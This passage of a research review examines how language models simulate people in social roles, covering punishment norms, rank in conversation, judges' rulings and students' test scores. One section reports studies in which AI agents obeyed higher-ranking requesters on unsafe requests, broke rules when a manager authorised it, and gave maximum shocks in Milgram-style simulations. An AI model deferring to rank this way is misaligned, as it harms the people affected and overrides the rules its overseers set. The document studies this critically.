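F1 can also mislead when it is used to compare kinds of observer. On whether observers would impose a sanction, the models' average F1 was about 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. Rai and colleagues conclude that models understand strangers worst, although elsewhere they give 0.69 and 0.56 for the two closer groups, so the size of the fall is uncertain. If people expect a sanction in a share b of cases, a program that always predicts a sanction has a precision of b, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). Based on the human figures for doing nothing, b is roughly 0.78 for close ties and 0.40 for strangers, so the program would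 score about 0.88 and 0.57. Its score falls by a third even though it ignores social distance. Much of the models' decline could therefore come from sanctions by strangers being rare. The direct comparison of how often each reaction occurs is better evidence of a punitive bias.

Every model also favoured the middle of the emotional intensity scale, whereas people used all levels about equally. The models' answers had significantly lower entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. Some of this difference is expected, because the human answers come from 871 people with different habits and each model is more like a single respondent. It would still be a problem for anyone using one model to simulate a whole neighbourhood.

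The models also overestimated how sharply the chance of a sanction rises with an observer's emotion. Among people, the chance rose gradually as the emotion grew stronger. In several models, a sanction was almost certain even when the emotion was only moderate, especially when the observer was a weak tie, such as an acquaintance, or a stranger.

### Models that punish in games

Models have overdone punishing as well as predicting that others will punish. In the trust experiment by Cross and colleagues, the simplest agents punished every selfish player. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults in a similar game. It gave each simulated player the profile of a real participant. In the game, one player divides 30 points with another. An observer who holds 10 points can then pay a fee of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings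 to nothing.

If the divider keeps 16 points and hands over 14, and the fee is 9, an observer who punishes gives up nearly everything to wipe out the earnings of someone who took one point more than an equal share. People punished less when the split was nearly fair or the fee was high. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high and depended less on the fee. For o3-mini, the odds of punishing were about 12 times those for people. If people punished in 30 per cent of cases, for example, o3-mini would punish in about 83 per cent.

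These are older models. The two that reasoned before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people than the two that did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that models treat "punish unfairness" as the correct answer to a test, and that they can do so because they have nothing at stake. Being asked to report their feelings made both people and models punish more, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people.

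### Where the bias may come from

Rai and colleagues offer three possible causes. Training text may contain more moral outrage than everyday restraint, which is plausible because people rarely write about the rude stranger they ignored. Post-training may reward decisive answers that take a clear moral line. Safety policies may also push models towards open condemnation. The study can't separate these causes because it tested only models that had gone through post-training. Giving the same scenarios to a model before and after post-training would show whether the bias was already there. Assistants tend to be too agreeable when they play people in conversation, so if post-training causes the bias, it must make models expect harsh reactions from others even as it makes their own behaviour gentler.

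People may also exaggerate how much others punish, and Rai and colleagues think that models could be amplifying this error. If so, the models are even further from real conduct than from the raters' expectations. The Dutch diaries don't clearly support this. The diarists confronted offenders after 35 per cent of violations, as often as the American raters expected of close ties and more often than they expected of anyone else. However, the diarists were sometimes the victims, which makes confrontation much more likely, and the two studies cover different countries.

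An American benchmark can't measure the size of the error in other countries. Eriksson and colleagues found that people in countries with higher median incomes rated gossip as more appropriate (a correlation of 0.58) and physical confrontation as less appropriate (−0.67). The same prediction of gossip could be too high for one society and about right for another. Rai and colleagues also did not vary the wording of their prompts. They expect the results to hold with other wordings because the errors change systematically with social distance, but this is untested.

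### What the error would do to a simulated community

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in front of n strangers, each of whom confronts the agent with probability q. If the agent loses s in each confrontation, the expected loss is n × q × s. With ten strangers, the human figure of 8 per cent and a loss of 1 per confrontation, the expected loss is 0.8, so an agent who gains 1 by breaking the rule comes out ahead. If the simulated strangers confront people twice as often, the expected loss rises to 1.6 and the agent is better off following the rule. A researcher using the simulation would conclude that the rule can survive without official enforcement, when among real people it would not.

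This calculation assumes that agents respond to punishment as people do, and they may not. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested groups of four agents running on Qwen 2.5 models, in which each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a common fund. In people, the chance to punish one another raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. It lowered the agents' contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens, depending on the model's size. At three of the six sizes, agents who gave more also received more punishment. Agents running on the largest model did direct punishment at those who gave little, but contributions still did not rise. These models are small by current standards, but the results show that agents' willingness to punish does not necessarily increase cooperation.

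Punishing too much can also wear out the punishers. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated diners who split the bill and are tempted to order the expensive meal. Punishing costs the punisher something and usually costs the target more. After a meal, an agent with payoff π_A compares itself with a random other agent and copies that agent's strategy with probability

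1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A)))

where π_B is the other agent's payoff and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. If β is 1, a punisher who has fallen one point behind an easygoing diner switches with a probability of 73 per cent, and one who has fallen four points behind switches with a probability of 98 per cent. Agents that punish every small lapse would soon give way to agents that never punish, unless somebody also punishes the easygoing. Some of the agents, called moralists, did exactly that. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues found that punishment strengthened cooperation, but their prompts told each agent whom to punish, so the result doesn't show which metanorms a model would apply by itself.

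Extra punishment does not necessarily favour the norm a researcher has in mind. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), GPT-4 agents played Axelrod's game and discussed each round. In groups where almost everyone cheated, the agents punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that they were disturbing the order.

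## Conversations between superiors and subordinates

A model may know how people react to a broken norm and still not act as a person in a given job would. Much of how people act at work depends on whether they are talking to a superior or a subordinate. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play both sides of such conversations. They looked for four effects of rank reported in earlier studies of people: effects on which pronouns speakers use, how far they adapt to each other's style, how easily they persuade each other and whether they comply with harmful requests.

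The emotion benchmark paired authorities with clients, such as a nurse with a patient. Most of the 14 role pairs here are two ranks of one profession, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous-chef, or bishop and priest. Vijjini and colleagues took the personas from PersonaHub, a public collection of short character descriptions, and used about ten persona pairs for each role pair. For example, one principal encourages the physics and biology teachers to work together, and one history teacher sympathises with the Whig party. Three people checked 50 of the persona pairs and on average judged 96.5 per cent of them unequal in status.

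However, a speaker with higher status does not always have authority over the other. The personas include a hotel manager and a pet shop employee, and the selection procedure does not require a manager and an employee to share a workplace. Some of the "subordinates" may therefore have had no reason to defer.

The same model wrote both speakers' lines in each conversation, which ran for up to 15 turns. The table shows the results for three of the effects. The first figure in each cell is for the lower-ranking speaker and the second for the higher-ranking one.

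| Model | "I", "me", "my" (% of words) | "We", "us", "our" (% of words) | Style categories adapted (of 8) | Partner persuaded (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.15 / 0.77 | 3.15 / 3.71 | 4.2 / 4.0 | 15.7 / 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32 / 1.66 | 2.94 / 3.66 | 4.0 / 3.9 | 19.5 / 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48 / 2.39 | 4.13 / 4.30 | 7.1 / 6.4 | 16.9 / 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 / 2.02 | 3.91 / 4.07 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 20.5 / 26.6 |
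| Phi | 0.35 / 0.36 | 1.30 / 1.34 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 18.3 / 24.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 7.1 / 7.0 | 25.0 / 30.9 |

### Who says "I" and who says "we"

*Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Graesser, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) found in five studies of small groups that people of lower rank focus more on themselves and people of higher rank more on others. The American Scholar's *The Powerless I* explains that high-status speakers say "I" less and "we" and "you" more. This was true both of real ranks, as in e-mails between students and professors, and of ranks the researchers assigned.

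Vijjini and colleagues gave each pair of personas a joint task, such as designing a school module on law and history in the Gulf region, and counted the pronouns each speaker used. In GPT-4.1's conversations, the lower-ranking speaker used about 23 first-person singular pronouns per thousand words and the higher-ranking speaker about 17. The higher-ranking speaker used "we" more, as higher-ranking people do. Both Llama models showed the same pattern much more weakly. For the smaller one, the difference in singular pronouns was about a twentieth of the standard deviation between conversations, compared with about seven-tenths for GPT-4.1. Phi and Qwen showed no significant difference.

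If the higher-ranking speaker usually opened the conversation, turn order could explain part of the difference in pronouns. In one sample dialogue, the principal opens by suggesting that "we could involve our physics and biology teachers", and the teacher replies, "I think that's a fantastic idea." Someone proposing a joint project would say "we" and someone giving an opinion on it would say "I", whatever their ranks.

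### Adapting to the other speaker's style

People often pick up the style of whoever they are talking to. To measure this, Vijjini and colleagues first had speakers in each role talk to others in the same role. Suppose that pronouns make up 1 per cent of a principal's words among principals and 4 per cent of a teacher's words among teachers. The midpoint is 2.5 per cent, so when the two talk to each other, the principal counts as adapting if the principal's rate is above that and the teacher counts as adapting if the teacher's rate is below it. Each speaker's score is the number of categories in which the speaker adapts, out of eight categories of function words such as articles and prepositions.

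The lower-ranking speaker scored slightly higher in every model, but none of these differences was significant. The GPT models scored lowest, at about 4. Vijjini and colleagues suggest that the GPT models' training favours concise, neutral conversation. But they ran these models through Sotopia, a framework for simulating social interactions, and prompted the other models directly, so the set-up may have contributed to the difference.

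The scores are also hard to interpret. By this definition, both speakers can count as adapting in the same category only if their order reverses, so that the principal now uses more pronouns than the teacher. If they both settled on 3 per cent, the principal would count as adapting and the teacher would not. The scores of two speakers who converged completely would therefore add up to 8.

The scores for Llama 8B add up to 13.8, so the speakers must have traded places in at least 5.8 of the eight categories on average. Adapting to someone normally means becoming more like them, so this suggests that the measure is picking up something else. The GPT models' low scores don't establish that these models adapted least. Their scores add up to about 8, which fits complete convergence but also fits no adaptation beyond chance, since tossing a coin for each category would give each speaker an average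 score of 4.

The best-known human evidence uses a different measure. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, asked how much one speaker's use of a category m raises the chance that the next reply contains it:

C = P(reply contains m | previous turn contains m) − P(reply contains m)

In arguments before the US Supreme Court, lawyers echoed the Justices more than the Justices echoed them. The lawyers also adapted more to Justices who later voted against their side. On Wikipedia, editors echoed administrators more than they echoed other editors, and those who became administrators echoed others less after their promotion. Administrators echoed people more than ordinary editors did, which seems to contradict the theory, but they had already done so before they were promoted. The comparison before and after promotion is especially useful for judging role conditioning,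 because the same people are in both roles.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues stress that they measure the immediate reply and not overall word rates, which Vijjini and colleagues measured. The models might have shown a clearer effect of rank, or none, on the measure used for humans.

Researchers disagree even about whether people echo the function words of powerful speakers more. A longer turn is more likely to contain any given kind of word, and the length of people's turns varies with their power. In *Not that much power*, Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018) reanalysed the same conversations. Once they accounted for the length of the previous turn, the extra echoing of administrators disappeared and the effect for Justices reversed. *Follow my language* (2018) did find that people with less power adapt their sentence structure to that of people with more power, who do not adapt in return.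 For function words, though, a model that showed no effect of rank might be realistic.

### Persuasion by rank

For the persuasion test, Vijjini and colleagues took the first two turns of existing dialogues in which one person tries to change another's mind. In one dialogue, the persuader wants money for special education and the partner is reluctant to take it from the sports budget. The models continued the conversation, with the persuader as the superior in one condition and the subordinate in the other. GPT-5 then judged whether the partner had been convinced. Human annotators agreed with its judgments about four times out of five.

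Superiors persuaded their partners more often than subordinates did in all six models. Low-status speakers persuaded GPT-5 agents in 15.7 per cent of conversations and high-status speakers in 18.2 per cent, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. For Qwen the difference was 5.9 points.

Detecting differences this small requires large samples. Vijjini and colleagues describe ten conversations for each pair of roles, with three pairs left out because no topic suited them. If that was the whole sample, each condition had about 110 conversations, and the standard error of GPT-5's difference was about 5 points, twice the difference. The direction is better supported than the size because it was the same for all six models. But the models continued the same openings, so their results are not independent.

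Exchanging the ranks also changes both speakers at once, so a superior may succeed because subordinates give way easily, or a subordinate may fail because superiors are stubborn. Adding conversations between equals would help separate these explanations, but equals may not be a neutral baseline. In *Appeasing Equals*, Fragale, Sumanth and colleagues studied a year of e-mails at a division of Enron and found that people also defer to colleagues of their own rank.

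Vijjini and colleagues call the result authority bias, which they define as giving extra weight to a high-status source even when its statements are no more accurate. But a laboratory technician who defers to the director about which research to fund may reasonably assume that the director knows more about it. To show a bias, the test would need topics on which the superior's job gives them no extra knowledge.

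In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Mario Giulianelli, a linguist who did not take part in the research, suggests another test, which is whether agents can gain influence by adapting to their partner's wording, as human subordinates sometimes can.

### Conversation length, instructions, model size and training

The effects changed little as conversations went on. Between the fifth and the fifteenth turn, GPT-5's difference in singular pronouns shrank from 0.52 to 0.40 points, while its difference in plural pronouns grew from 0.46 to 0.55. The superior's advantage in persuasion fell from 5.9 to 5.1 points in Qwen and stayed at about 3 points in GPT-5. Style adaptation rose in the smaller models but not in the GPT models. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that rank matters most in the first few exchanges, but in GPT-5 only the difference in singular pronouns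 clearly fits that conclusion.

They then defined each effect in the prompt and asked the models to show a high degree of it, a low degree or none. When GPT-5 agents were told to show no authority bias, superiors persuaded them in 1.8 per cent of conversations and subordinates in 1.6 per cent. The gap nearly disappeared, but only because the agents almost never changed their positions. A person without authority bias would still respond to a good argument, so this was a poor simulation of an impartial employee. Asking for a high degree of bias barely changed GPT-5's figures. In Llama 8B and Qwen, asking for no bias reduced the gap by only 1.2 to 1.5 points.

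When instructed to show no pronoun effect, GPT-5 still produced a difference of 0.69 points in plural pronouns, larger than the original 0.56. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, because it described the effect as a statistically significant difference between the speakers without specifying which speaker should use which pronoun more.

Rank seemed to affect persuasion less in larger models. The superior's advantage was 4.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 1.8 points in the 72-billion one. In the main results for Llama, it fell from 6.1 points in the smaller model to 1.6 in the larger. But a breakdown by turn puts the advantage in the larger Llama at 5.2 to 5.6 points, because it reports a much higher success rate for superiors than the main results. If the breakdown is right, size made little difference in Llama. Pronouns and style did not change systematically with size.

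Vijjini and colleagues also compared models after two stages of post-training, the first teaching a model from example answers and the second teaching it which of two answers people prefer. The persuasion gap was 3.4 points after the first stage and 3.8 after the second in Mistral 7B, and 2.7 and 2.9 in OLMo 32B. They infer that the effect comes mainly from the original training on text. The comparison can't establish this, because both versions had already learned from example answers. Testing it would require a version trained only to predict text.

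### The right direction without a known size

The realism claims rest on agreement with the direction of older findings. No study has given human principals and teachers the same tasks and counted their pronouns, so nobody knows how large the differences should be. Vijjini and colleagues take the strong pronoun effect in the GPT models as a sign of high realism, but it could equally be an exaggeration. If the true difference in singular pronouns were 0.1 points, the larger Llama would be nearly right at 0.09, and GPT-4.1 would overstate it more than sixfold.

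The size of the difference between ranks also depends on how a conversation begins. When Llama 8B continued everyday human dialogues instead of openings written by a model, the difference in singular pronouns rose from 0.06 to 0.31 points. The direction stayed the same, and Vijjini and colleagues describe the impact as minimal, but a fivefold change matters for estimating how differently the two ranks speak.

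A proper human benchmark would need pairs of people to work through the same tasks, with ranks assigned at random and swapped halfway. Models could then play the same pairs, with only rank changed in their personas. In the existing study, a principal interested in law and a history teacher differ in more than rank. The results show that stating a rank can change how a model talks and how easily it gives way, but not whether either changes by the right amount.

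### A faithful subordinate and a safe assistant

The agents also complied slightly more with unsafe requests when the requester's stated rank was higher. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that models followed rules much less often when a manager had authorised a breach. Such deference is worrying in an assistant, but it might make a simulation more accurate, because people also do things for a superior that they would otherwise refuse.

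Unlike the conversation study, a simulation of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment can be compared with human results from the same situation. In Milgram's experiment, participants were told to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this, and 26 of 40 continued to the end. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), 75 of 100 participants simulated by an early OpenAI model did the same. The difference of 10 percentage points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 9, so the simulated participants were roughly as obedient as the human ones. However, the model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of the experiment.

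Newer systems behave similarly. Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa told CTech in the interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* that agents based on ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi went to the final shock in 79 per cent of 80 runs. Afterwards the agents rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. In *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that most of the 11 open models they tested reached or came close to the last level before refusing.

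Since 65 per cent of Milgram's participants obeyed, an accurate simulation of them should obey in about 65 per cent of runs, while a safe assistant should always refuse. Training a model to refuse regardless of the asker's rank will therefore make it worse at simulating people who obey.

This matters outside the laboratory because companies also assign roles to the AI assistants they deploy. Manjunath, who co-wrote the conversation study, says in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, that an assistant deployed as a nurse or a paralegal "inherits a social position" and the pressures that come with it. To teach trainee doctors not to rely on being corrected, a hospital might want a simulated junior nurse who sometimes fails to question a doctor's wrong dose, but it would want an AI nursing assistant on the ward to question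 the dose every time.

Senior roles carry their own risks. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a guard persona was enough to produce dehumanising language, without any instruction to do harm.

Researchers can reduce the conflict by asking a model to predict what people would do instead of having it play a role. For example, they can ask what share of employees would carry out a harmful order and compare the estimate with what people did. This works for a single decision, but it is less useful for studying what happens afterwards, such as whether colleagues object or copy the person who obeyed, because an agent then has to play that person.

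## Language models in the role of a judge

Asking a model to predict what people would do helps only if its predictions are right. Checking this for a profession requires data on how its members made the same decision under controlled conditions. Such data are rare, but they exist for US federal judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 31 of these judges decide a fictitious war-crimes appeal. Researchers later gave GPT-4o the same case.

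### The general's appeal

Each judge had 50 minutes to act as an appeals judge at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes. He had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The only legal dispute between the two sides was whether aiding a crime requires "specific direction", meaning help aimed at the crime itself and not just at the group's war effort. The prosecution agreed that the general must go free if specific direction is required.

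Spamann and Klöhn varied two features of the case at random. One was an earlier decision by the same tribunal. Some judges received Šainović, which rejected the requirement and so supported the conviction, while others received Vasiljević, which mentioned the requirement and so supported an acquittal. The other was the general's character. He was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Regret may affect a sentence, but it has no bearing on whether the general committed the crime.

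| General | Precedent supports | Judges who upheld the conviction | If only precedent mattered | If only sympathy mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | Acquittal | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0% | 0% |
| Horvat | Conviction | 4 of 11 (36%) | 100% | 0% |
| Vuković | Acquittal | 6 of 8 (75%) | 0% | 100% |
| Vuković | Conviction | 6 of 6 (100%) | 100% | 100% |

The counts come from Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix*, which lists each judge's decision and reasons, and the last row follows from the 45-percentage-point gap they report between the two generals. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction in 12 of 14 cases and Horvat's in 7 of 17. Only 15 of the 31 rulings agreed with the precedent, about as many as expected by chance.

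The judges' written reasons did not reveal this. They dealt with the precedent, the statute and the consequences for future wars. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to discount it. Spamann and Klöhn also described the experiment to law professors, who wrongly expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the general's character, so the professors would have been right about their own students. The students also consulted the documents differently from the judges and wrote different kinds of reasons.

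### GPT-4o decides the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o all four versions of the appeal. As with the students, the precedent strongly affected its decisions and the general's character did not. According to *Study*, a news report on the experiment (Mousicos 2025), GPT-4o followed precedent in more than 90 per cent of cases and the students did in 85 per cent. These figures are rough, but both are far above the judges' 48 per cent. The materials differed slightly, because GPT-4o received summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute, while the judges could open the full documents.

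Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide as the judges had. In one prompt, they explained legal realism, the theory that judges respond to social and emotional considerations as well as to legal rules. In another, they urged it to think about justice more broadly than the law does. It followed the precedent both times. When they told it outright to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

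The most telling failure came when Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule. This prompt doesn't require the model to do anything improper, since a person can predict that judges will be swayed without being swayed. GPT-4o still gave the answer the precedent supported, even though the original results had been public since 2016 and its training data may well have included some account of them. In January 2025, Posner and Saran reported that their prompts had little success, and in the October revision they changed this to no success.

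Their summary attributes the model's formalism, its habit of deciding by legal rules alone, to its architecture, but failed prompts can't establish that. Post-training could be responsible, since it teaches a model to give reasons an assistant could defend, and evaluators and reviewers were among the roles Lu and colleagues found closest to the assistant.

Posner has since offered a simpler explanation. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he argued that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which give the formal reasoning but not the motives behind it. This fits the experiment well, since anyone who had read only the 31 judges' reasons would also conclude that the general's character played no part. It would also explain why the law professors made the same wrong prediction as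 the model, since they too know judging largely from what judges write. It implies that more text of the same kind would not correct the error, and that a model would need records of decisions in which the law stayed the same and the parties changed.

### Judges in seven countries

These comparisons treat 31 judges as the standard, a small number to divide into four groups. The 45-point gap between the generals has a standard error of about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 15 to 74. The effect of precedent is even less certain. The estimate is 5 points in the wrong direction, but the data are also compatible with an effect of nearly 30 points in the right direction.

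Some verdicts were not real decisions either. Two of the ten judges who freed Horvat gave reasons for convicting him and had evidently entered the wrong verdict. Another wrote that there had not been enough time to form a judgment. Counting the two mistaken entries as convictions raises the number of judges who convicted Horvat from 7 of 17 to 9.

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Overall, the judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction 9 points more often, a difference just short of statistical significance. The 299 judges include 29 of the Americans, and by a rough calculation, the gap among the other 270 was only 5 or 6 points.

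Precedent also had a small effect. Outside the United States, Spamann and colleagues added a third precedent that supported acquittal as strongly as possible. It was a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision in the case they had based the appeal on, so its facts matched the appeal's. Judges who received it upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points less often than those who received the precedent for conviction.

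The larger study therefore shifts the main criticism of GPT-4o as a simulated judge to its heavy reliance on precedent. The general's character did not affect the model's decisions, but this may be a small error, because it barely affected most judges' decisions either.

That conclusion applies to precedents that leave room for argument. Spamann and colleagues point out that every American court has followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, including those that had previously decided the other way. Lower courts know that a higher court will overturn their decisions if they disobey, and everyone agrees on what the ruling means. To simulate judges well, a model would have to distinguish the precedents that judges treat as binding from those that they cite but that have little influence on them.

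### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

The same question arises in purely domestic cases. Lawyers distinguish between rules, which attach a result to a definite fact ("do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour"), and standards, which require the judge to weigh several considerations ("drive at a reasonable speed").

American courts use both rules and standards to decide which state's law governs an accident. Open Casebook's *What Law To Apply?* explains that under the older approach, a rule, the court applies the law of the state where the last event needed to make someone liable took place. Under the newer approach, a standard, the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the accident and the people in it. Suppose two friends from one state crash just across the border in another, where passengers can sue a driver only for gross carelessness.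 The injured passenger may get nothing under the rule, because the second state's law applies, but under the standard the court could well choose the law of the state where both friends live.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an accident case of this kind. They told each judge that they sat in either Wyoming, which uses the rule, or South Dakota, which uses the standard, and asked them to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. They also varied which law was correct and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, add that the judges leaned somewhat towards the injured party, and that those who should have applied the standard tended to use the older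 rule instead.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5. It reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 judges did so in 52 per cent of cases, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* With two possible answers, the judges as a group did hardly better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, made no errors, although some other models did.

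Under the rule, the case has one right answer, and GPT-5, with its perfect score, read the law more reliably than the judges did in the time they had. The score is harder to interpret under the standard. Posner and Saran count every departure from the legally expected result as an error, but they accept that a judge who departs from it may be using the discretion a standard gives. GPT-5 was as uniform under the standard as under the rule, although competent judges who weigh the same considerations will sometimes disagree.

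The judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law under the rule, as legal theory would predict, but the difference could be due to chance. Like the judges, GPT-5 disregarded sympathy. However, a researcher who replaced the 61 judges with 61 runs of GPT-5 would get a unanimous court, whereas the real judges divided about 32 to 29.

Consistency in this case does not carry over to every legal task. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and did not match people's.

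### Knowing the law and predicting the judge

The accident case is clear evidence that GPT-5 had learned the official norm of a judge's role, which is to apply the governing law whoever the parties are. The war-crimes appeal is less clear evidence that GPT-4o had learned it. Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges, but their claim assumes that the law required the judges to follow the precedent.

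Spamann and Klöhn had chosen precedents that a judge could properly set aside. In Vasiljević, the court mentioned specific direction only in passing, while explaining a different kind of liability, and lawyers do not consider such remarks binding. Nine judges upheld a conviction despite this precedent, and six of them explained why it did not settle the matter. One wrote that the statute lists planning, instigating and ordering a crime before it adds "otherwise aided and abetted", so the last category must cover less direct help. This is ordinary legal reasoning. A model that almost always follows the most recent precedent may be giving a passing remark more weight than the official norm allows.

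This doesn't clear the judges of bias. The same arguments were available in Horvat's case and in Vuković's, and random assignment should have spread the judges who found them convincing across both. Each judge's reasons may be legally sound, but the pattern across all 31 shows that something besides the law affected the result. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to know whether a model simulates judges well has to check whether its decisions change when theirs do, because a single opinion can't show this, however convincing it is.

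To test whether the word "judge" in the prompt has any effect, a researcher could give a model the appeal twice, once as a federal judge and once as a law student. If the model behaved like the human participants, precedent would affect its decisions much more in the student role. If its decisions were the same both times, it would be giving its default answer regardless of the assigned role.

### Sentences and answers to students

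*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares language models with real judges on sentencing. Every model tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

As with everyday norms, the comparison favours the models because it measures individual judges against an average. A program that always gave the average sentence would have no error by this measure, but it would also remove the disagreement among judges that a defendant faces in a real court. Closeness to the average shows that a model can roughly predict what judges impose, but not that the average sentence is right. Things that should not matter also affect judges' sentences. In the study of seven countries, the instructions explained the task with an example of 10,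 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a longer example tended to give longer sentences.

Stanford University (2026) describes a blind test in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons between answers to students' questions about contract law. They rated the models' answers significantly higher than those of fellow professors, and flagged them much less often as misleading or harmful. However, the models failed as a simulation of professors, because a faithful imitation would have won only about half the comparisons. A model can therefore fail to simulate a professional because it gives better answers than the professional would.

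### Whether judges' departures are mistakes

In a simulation of a court, the judges should depart from the law as often as real judges do, whether or not real judges are right to do so. But anyone who wants a model to advise or replace a judge has to decide whether such departures are right.

Posner and Saran regard the departures from the rules as a strength, because a judge who can set a rule aside can avoid a morally or socially bad result. They also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided as the law students did and few people think students are better judges than professionals. In the lecture, Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

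The argument from students is weak. Professionals can be better judges overall and still be worse in one respect, just as experienced drivers handle a car better than learners but may be more inclined to speed. The war-crimes appeal is also a poor example of wise discretion. Horvat and Vuković had done the same things with the same knowledge, so a judge who thought the law too harsh on generals who supply an ally should have applied that view to both. The two men differed in nationality as well as remorse, so some of the judges may have been reacting to one of them being a Serb. Spamann and Klöhn call the effect bias. In the accident case the judges did not favour the sympathetic party, so compassion for that party can't explain their departures there.

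The official norm supports the opposing view. *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes that judges swear to put aside their feelings about the parties. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* treats accuracy as the first component of fairness, and says a judge who misreads a statute has failed at the most basic level. Some judges and scholars hope that language models could reduce the role of personal choice in interpreting the law, but Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* rejects this as a false promise.

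Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, and Nancy Rapoport, a law professor, discuss Posner and Saran's experiment in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025). Norton says that if the law and the evidence compel a result that will make a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". Short of disobeying, she says, she can announce the decision in court instead of publishing an opinion, add a footnote explaining that a higher court's ruling binds her, or urge that court to reconsider. She also often warns the lawyers beforehand that they may regret the outcome and suggests that they settle.

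Neither experiment allowed for any of this. The judges and the models had to uphold or reverse a conviction, or choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. A judge who would have pressed both sides to settle had to either apply the law or break it, so the experiments may overstate how often judges break it in practice. They also didn't test whether a model playing a judge would warn the lawyers in time.

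## Playing people who make mistakes and disagree

GPT-5 was a poor stand-in for the judges in the accident case because it made no mistakes. Imitation is harder still when a model plays a pupil who is bad at subtraction or a neighbour who likes to argue, because to be convincing it has to hold back knowledge or good manners that the person lacks.

### Fifteen students and one mathematics test

Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play 15 American school students from poorer, middle-income and richer backgrounds. One student, Emma, works on her family's farm and struggles with basic algebra. Another, Zoe, already takes university mathematics. As each student, the models answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a college entrance test, under ideal conditions, under time pressure, and under time pressure with distractions.

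GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly in every persona. Claude got 95.0 per cent right as the poorer students and 91.1 per cent as the richer ones. Real students show the opposite pattern. In 2007, those from families earning more than $100,000 averaged 556 points in SAT mathematics, compared with 463 for those from families earning less than $30,000. Suresh converts this into a gap of 15.5 percentage points, but this is rough because SAT points are not proportional to correct answers.

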